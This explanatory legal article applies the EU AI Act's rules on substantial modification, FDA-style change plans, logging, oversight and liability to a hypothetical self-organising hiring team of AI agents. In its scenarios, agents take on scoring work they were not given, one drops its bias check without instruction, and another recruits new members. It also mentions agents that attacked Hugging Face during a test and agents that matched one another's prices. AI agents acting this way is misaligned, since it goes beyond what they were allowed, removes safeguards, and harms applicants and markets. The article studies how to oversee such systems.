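Systems on the list are exempt if they pose no significant risk, for example because they only do preparatory work. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that providers judge this themselves, though an authority can later disagree. (Schnurr wrote the paper for a think tank, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, with support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.) A self-organising team could lose the exemption without anyone noticing. If its agents were only supposed to file applications but started scoring them when work piled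 up, their work would no longer be preparatory.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements. These include risk management, technical documentation, accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a substantially modified system needs a new assessment, even if the same company goes on using it.

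The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a change as substantial if it happens after the system's release, was "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment", and either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. The table applies this definition to the hiring team, though an authority could read some of the cases differently.

| Change | Planned? | Effect | Substantial? |
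|---|---|---|---|
| B2 moves from reading to scoring | Yes | Scores may change within tested limits | No |
| B3 and B4 swap batches | No | None on compliance or purpose | No |
| B5 stops checking for bias and starts scoring | No | The team loses a safeguard | Probably |
| The team also assesses employees for promotion | No | New purpose | Probably |

The last case resembles one of Schnurr's examples, in which a retailer buys a system for ranking outside applicants and reconfigures it to evaluate its own staff. Other changes are harder to classify, such as extending the system to every job the retailer advertises or changing the weights that determine an applicant's score.

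Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which a new assessment needn't repeat tests on aspects that a modification didn't affect. But when agents use one another's work, it can be hard to tell which aspects were unaffected. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide when to raise an alarm afterwards. An update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarm system was calibrated to the old estimates and may now work less well. The combination has changed, even though neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification.

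The hiring team has the same problem if B1 starts writing shorter summaries and B3's scores change as a result. If the company assessed all six agents as one system, it can treat the effect on the scores as a change to that system. If it assessed them separately, the effect could easily fall outside every assessment.

### Could a company plan a whole set of configurations?

Article 43 has an exception for systems that "continue to learn" after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the time of the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A company might therefore describe a set of permitted configurations and argue that any switch between them was planned.

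The European Commission's *Recital 128* page, which gives the lawmakers' explanation of these rules, can support either side. It describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits a team that moves its agents between roles. But it also lists a new "software architecture" as a change that may require reassessment, and a reconfiguration could count as one. A team that reacts to a queue while its models stay the same also may not "learn" at all. Even then, the company could rely on the general definition, which excludes planned changes for every kind of system.

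A harder condition to meet is that the provider must determine the system's performance in advance as well as the changes. Suppose B1 to B4 may each read or score, as long as at least one agent does each job. That gives $2^4-2=14$ configurations. The company wants an 80% chance of noticing if the team shortlists 20% of one group but only 16% of an equally qualified group. At the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 1,440 test applications from each group. It can reuse them, but the team still has to process about

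$$14\times2\times1{,}440\approx40{,}000$$

applications. That is feasible. If all six agents could take any of the four roles, there would be $4^6=4{,}096$ ways to assign them, and the team would have to process almost 12 million.

A small set of tested configurations could therefore reasonably count as planned. A statement that the agents may organise themselves as they see fit could not, because it doesn't specify how the system will perform. This reading is untested, since the rules don't yet apply and no authority can have enforced them. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026.

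Companies also have a reason to describe the permitted set as broadly as they can. For most purposes in Annex III, including hiring, providers carry out the assessment themselves. Schnurr notes that the scope they choose helps determine who has to pay for reassessment later. A broad description saves the provider that cost, but its quality depends on the tests that support it.

Schnurr also suggests that the authorities consider checking periodically whether many minor updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. An annual check might be enough for software that a vendor updates every few months, but a team of agents that reorganises hundreds of times a day would need checks far more often, and software would have to do most of the checking.

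### A change plan modelled on medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a procedure for approving changes to medical devices in advance. Manufacturers generally have to make a new submission when a software change could significantly alter a device's safety or effectiveness, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. Under a predetermined change control plan, the FDA reviews certain future changes with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make them without applying again. The FDA issued its final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

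The guidance recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, an explanation of how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their impact. The outline below applies these parts to the hiring team as an illustration only, since the FDA doesn't regulate hiring software.

| Part of the plan | Content for the hiring team |
|---|---|
| Planned changes | B1 to B4 may switch between reading and scoring, with at least one agent in each role |
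| What stays fixed | B5 checks for bias, B6 drafts the shortlist, and a recruiter decides. The models and membership stay the same |
| Testing protocol | The company sets limits for accuracy and for differences between groups, then tests all 14 configurations and switches between them during a batch |
| Introducing a change | Software blocks any configuration outside the 14 and records every switch |
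| Impact assessment | For each configuration, the company describes who could be harmed, how the changes could interact, and which safeguards reduce the risk |
| Way back | If results for any group cross a limit, the team returns to its original configuration and a person investigates |

A manufacturer can test each new version of its software before release. The hiring team, however, may change several times an hour, so the company has to finish the tests before the team starts work. The plan therefore covers only the 14 configurations, and changing one of the models would require either its own entry in the plan or a new assessment.

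The FDA also reviews the plan before the product goes on sale. If the EU accepted such plans for hiring systems under its present rules, the company would both write and judge the plan.

### Duties while the system is running

Even after planning, the company must meet Article 12 of the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations that may lead to a substantial modification. For a self-organising team, these should include reconfigurations, such as B5 giving up the bias check.

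Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice unusual behaviour, override its results, stop it safely and stay aware of automation bias. An overseer's understanding of the hiring team may be out of date within two days, so the company should show its overseers the team's current configuration next to the shortlist.

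Article 26 covers deployers, the organisations that use a system under their own authority. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the system works. If they have reason to think it may pose a serious risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep any logs they control for at least six months.

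These duties give the provider a practical way to limit reorganisation. If its instructions permit 14 configurations and the deployer lets the team use a fifteenth, the deployer is not following them.

### Who is responsible for a change the agents made

If the company built the hiring team for its own use, it is both the provider and the deployer, so it can't pass responsibility to anyone else in the chain. A company that bought the team from a vendor becomes the new provider under Article 25 if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

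Article 25 is written as if a person or organisation made the change. If B5 stops running the bias check without being told to, the vendor can blame the company's backlog, and the company can blame the vendor's design. A sensible division, though the article doesn't spell it out, would be to hold the vendor responsible for changes that its product allows under normal use, and the company responsible if it removed a limit or gave the agents new access.

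The 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives more detail on what happens after a transfer. The original provider stops being the provider of that system but must help the new one by supplying technical documentation, explaining known limitations and ways the system can fail, and giving access for testing. It is exempt if it clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Schnurr finds no direct duty on the new provider to tell the original one about a modification, so the original provider may not know that its help is needed.

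The amended article also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and most outside suppliers of its parts, including AI models and tools. This requirement is hard to meet when teams recruit their own members. If B3 found a scoring agent on a marketplace, the provider would need an agreement with the agent's supplier before B3 added it to the team.

Purposes can also emerge from the agents' work. Suppose A5 starts ranking the invoice team's freelance suppliers by how reliable their invoices are. If the purchasing department then uses the ranking to decide whom to rehire, the team is taking part in recruitment, though nobody deployed it for that. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to such cases. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider states in documents and sales material, so agents can't change it by doing something else. But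 once managers know about the ranking and keep using it, they would find it hard to deny that the company has given the team a new purpose.

### When the rules apply

The amendment postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as the hiring team, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* notes that the delay did not change the obligations.

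Systems already in use on those dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that starts using a self-organising team of agents for hiring in November 2027 could argue that the team was designed to reorganise, so reorganising does not change its design. This argument is strongest when agents switch between roles the company planned, and weakest when the team takes on a new purpose. If authorities always accepted it, a team with very broad freedom to reorganise could avoid the rules for longer than a fixed team that people redesign openly.

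### Harm that comes from many interactions

An essay in the online magazine Social Europe raises a more basic objection. Lawyers usually try to trace a harm back to someone's act. When thousands of agents react to one another, the causes are spread across all of them, and it is unclear whether to blame the user, the deployer, the model's developer or whoever designed the rewards.

The hiring team could cause harm this way with only six agents. B1 leaves the reasons for career breaks out of its summaries to save space. B3 lowers the scores of candidates with unexplained gaps, and B4 copies B3. B5 would have detected the pattern, but it is helping with a backlog. The team rejects many qualified women who took parental leave. Each agent's choice looks minor, and an investigator might never establish which one mattered most.

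But the company's duties don't depend on the answer. It had to give competent people oversight of the team, monitor its results and keep its logs, whichever agent did what. EU discrimination law can apply to a neutral-looking practice that puts one group at a disadvantage, even if nobody intended it. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes "directly or indirectly". The company chose to let the agents reorganise and benefits from the result, so it is fair to hold the company responsible for what they do together.

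The essay also criticises the Act for focusing on individual models. This fairly describes its rules for the most advanced general-purpose models, but its high-risk rules apply to systems, and a company can treat a whole team of agents as one system.

Holding the organisation responsible is harder to justify when it had little control. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for changes of purpose could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose AI into providers of high-risk systems, with all the duties that brings. A rejected applicant who proves that a duty was broken may still have to show that the breach affected the decision to win compensation. Good logs would help the applicant show this, but the company holds them.

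The high-risk rules would also probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI ran all the agents, so the responsible organisation would have been easy to identify. But the agents were taking part in a security test, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market.

Responsibility is least clear when the agents belong to different organisations. In Anthropic's pricing experiment, agents matched one another's prices even without a private channel. If the sellers were separate companies, each could monitor its own agent, keep complete logs and still see only its agent reading a public price list. The essay compares this problem to banking, where repeated crises taught supervisors to examine the whole financial system as well as each bank. The AI Act's high-risk rules put duties on individual providers and deployers but don't require any of them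 to test how the whole market behaves.
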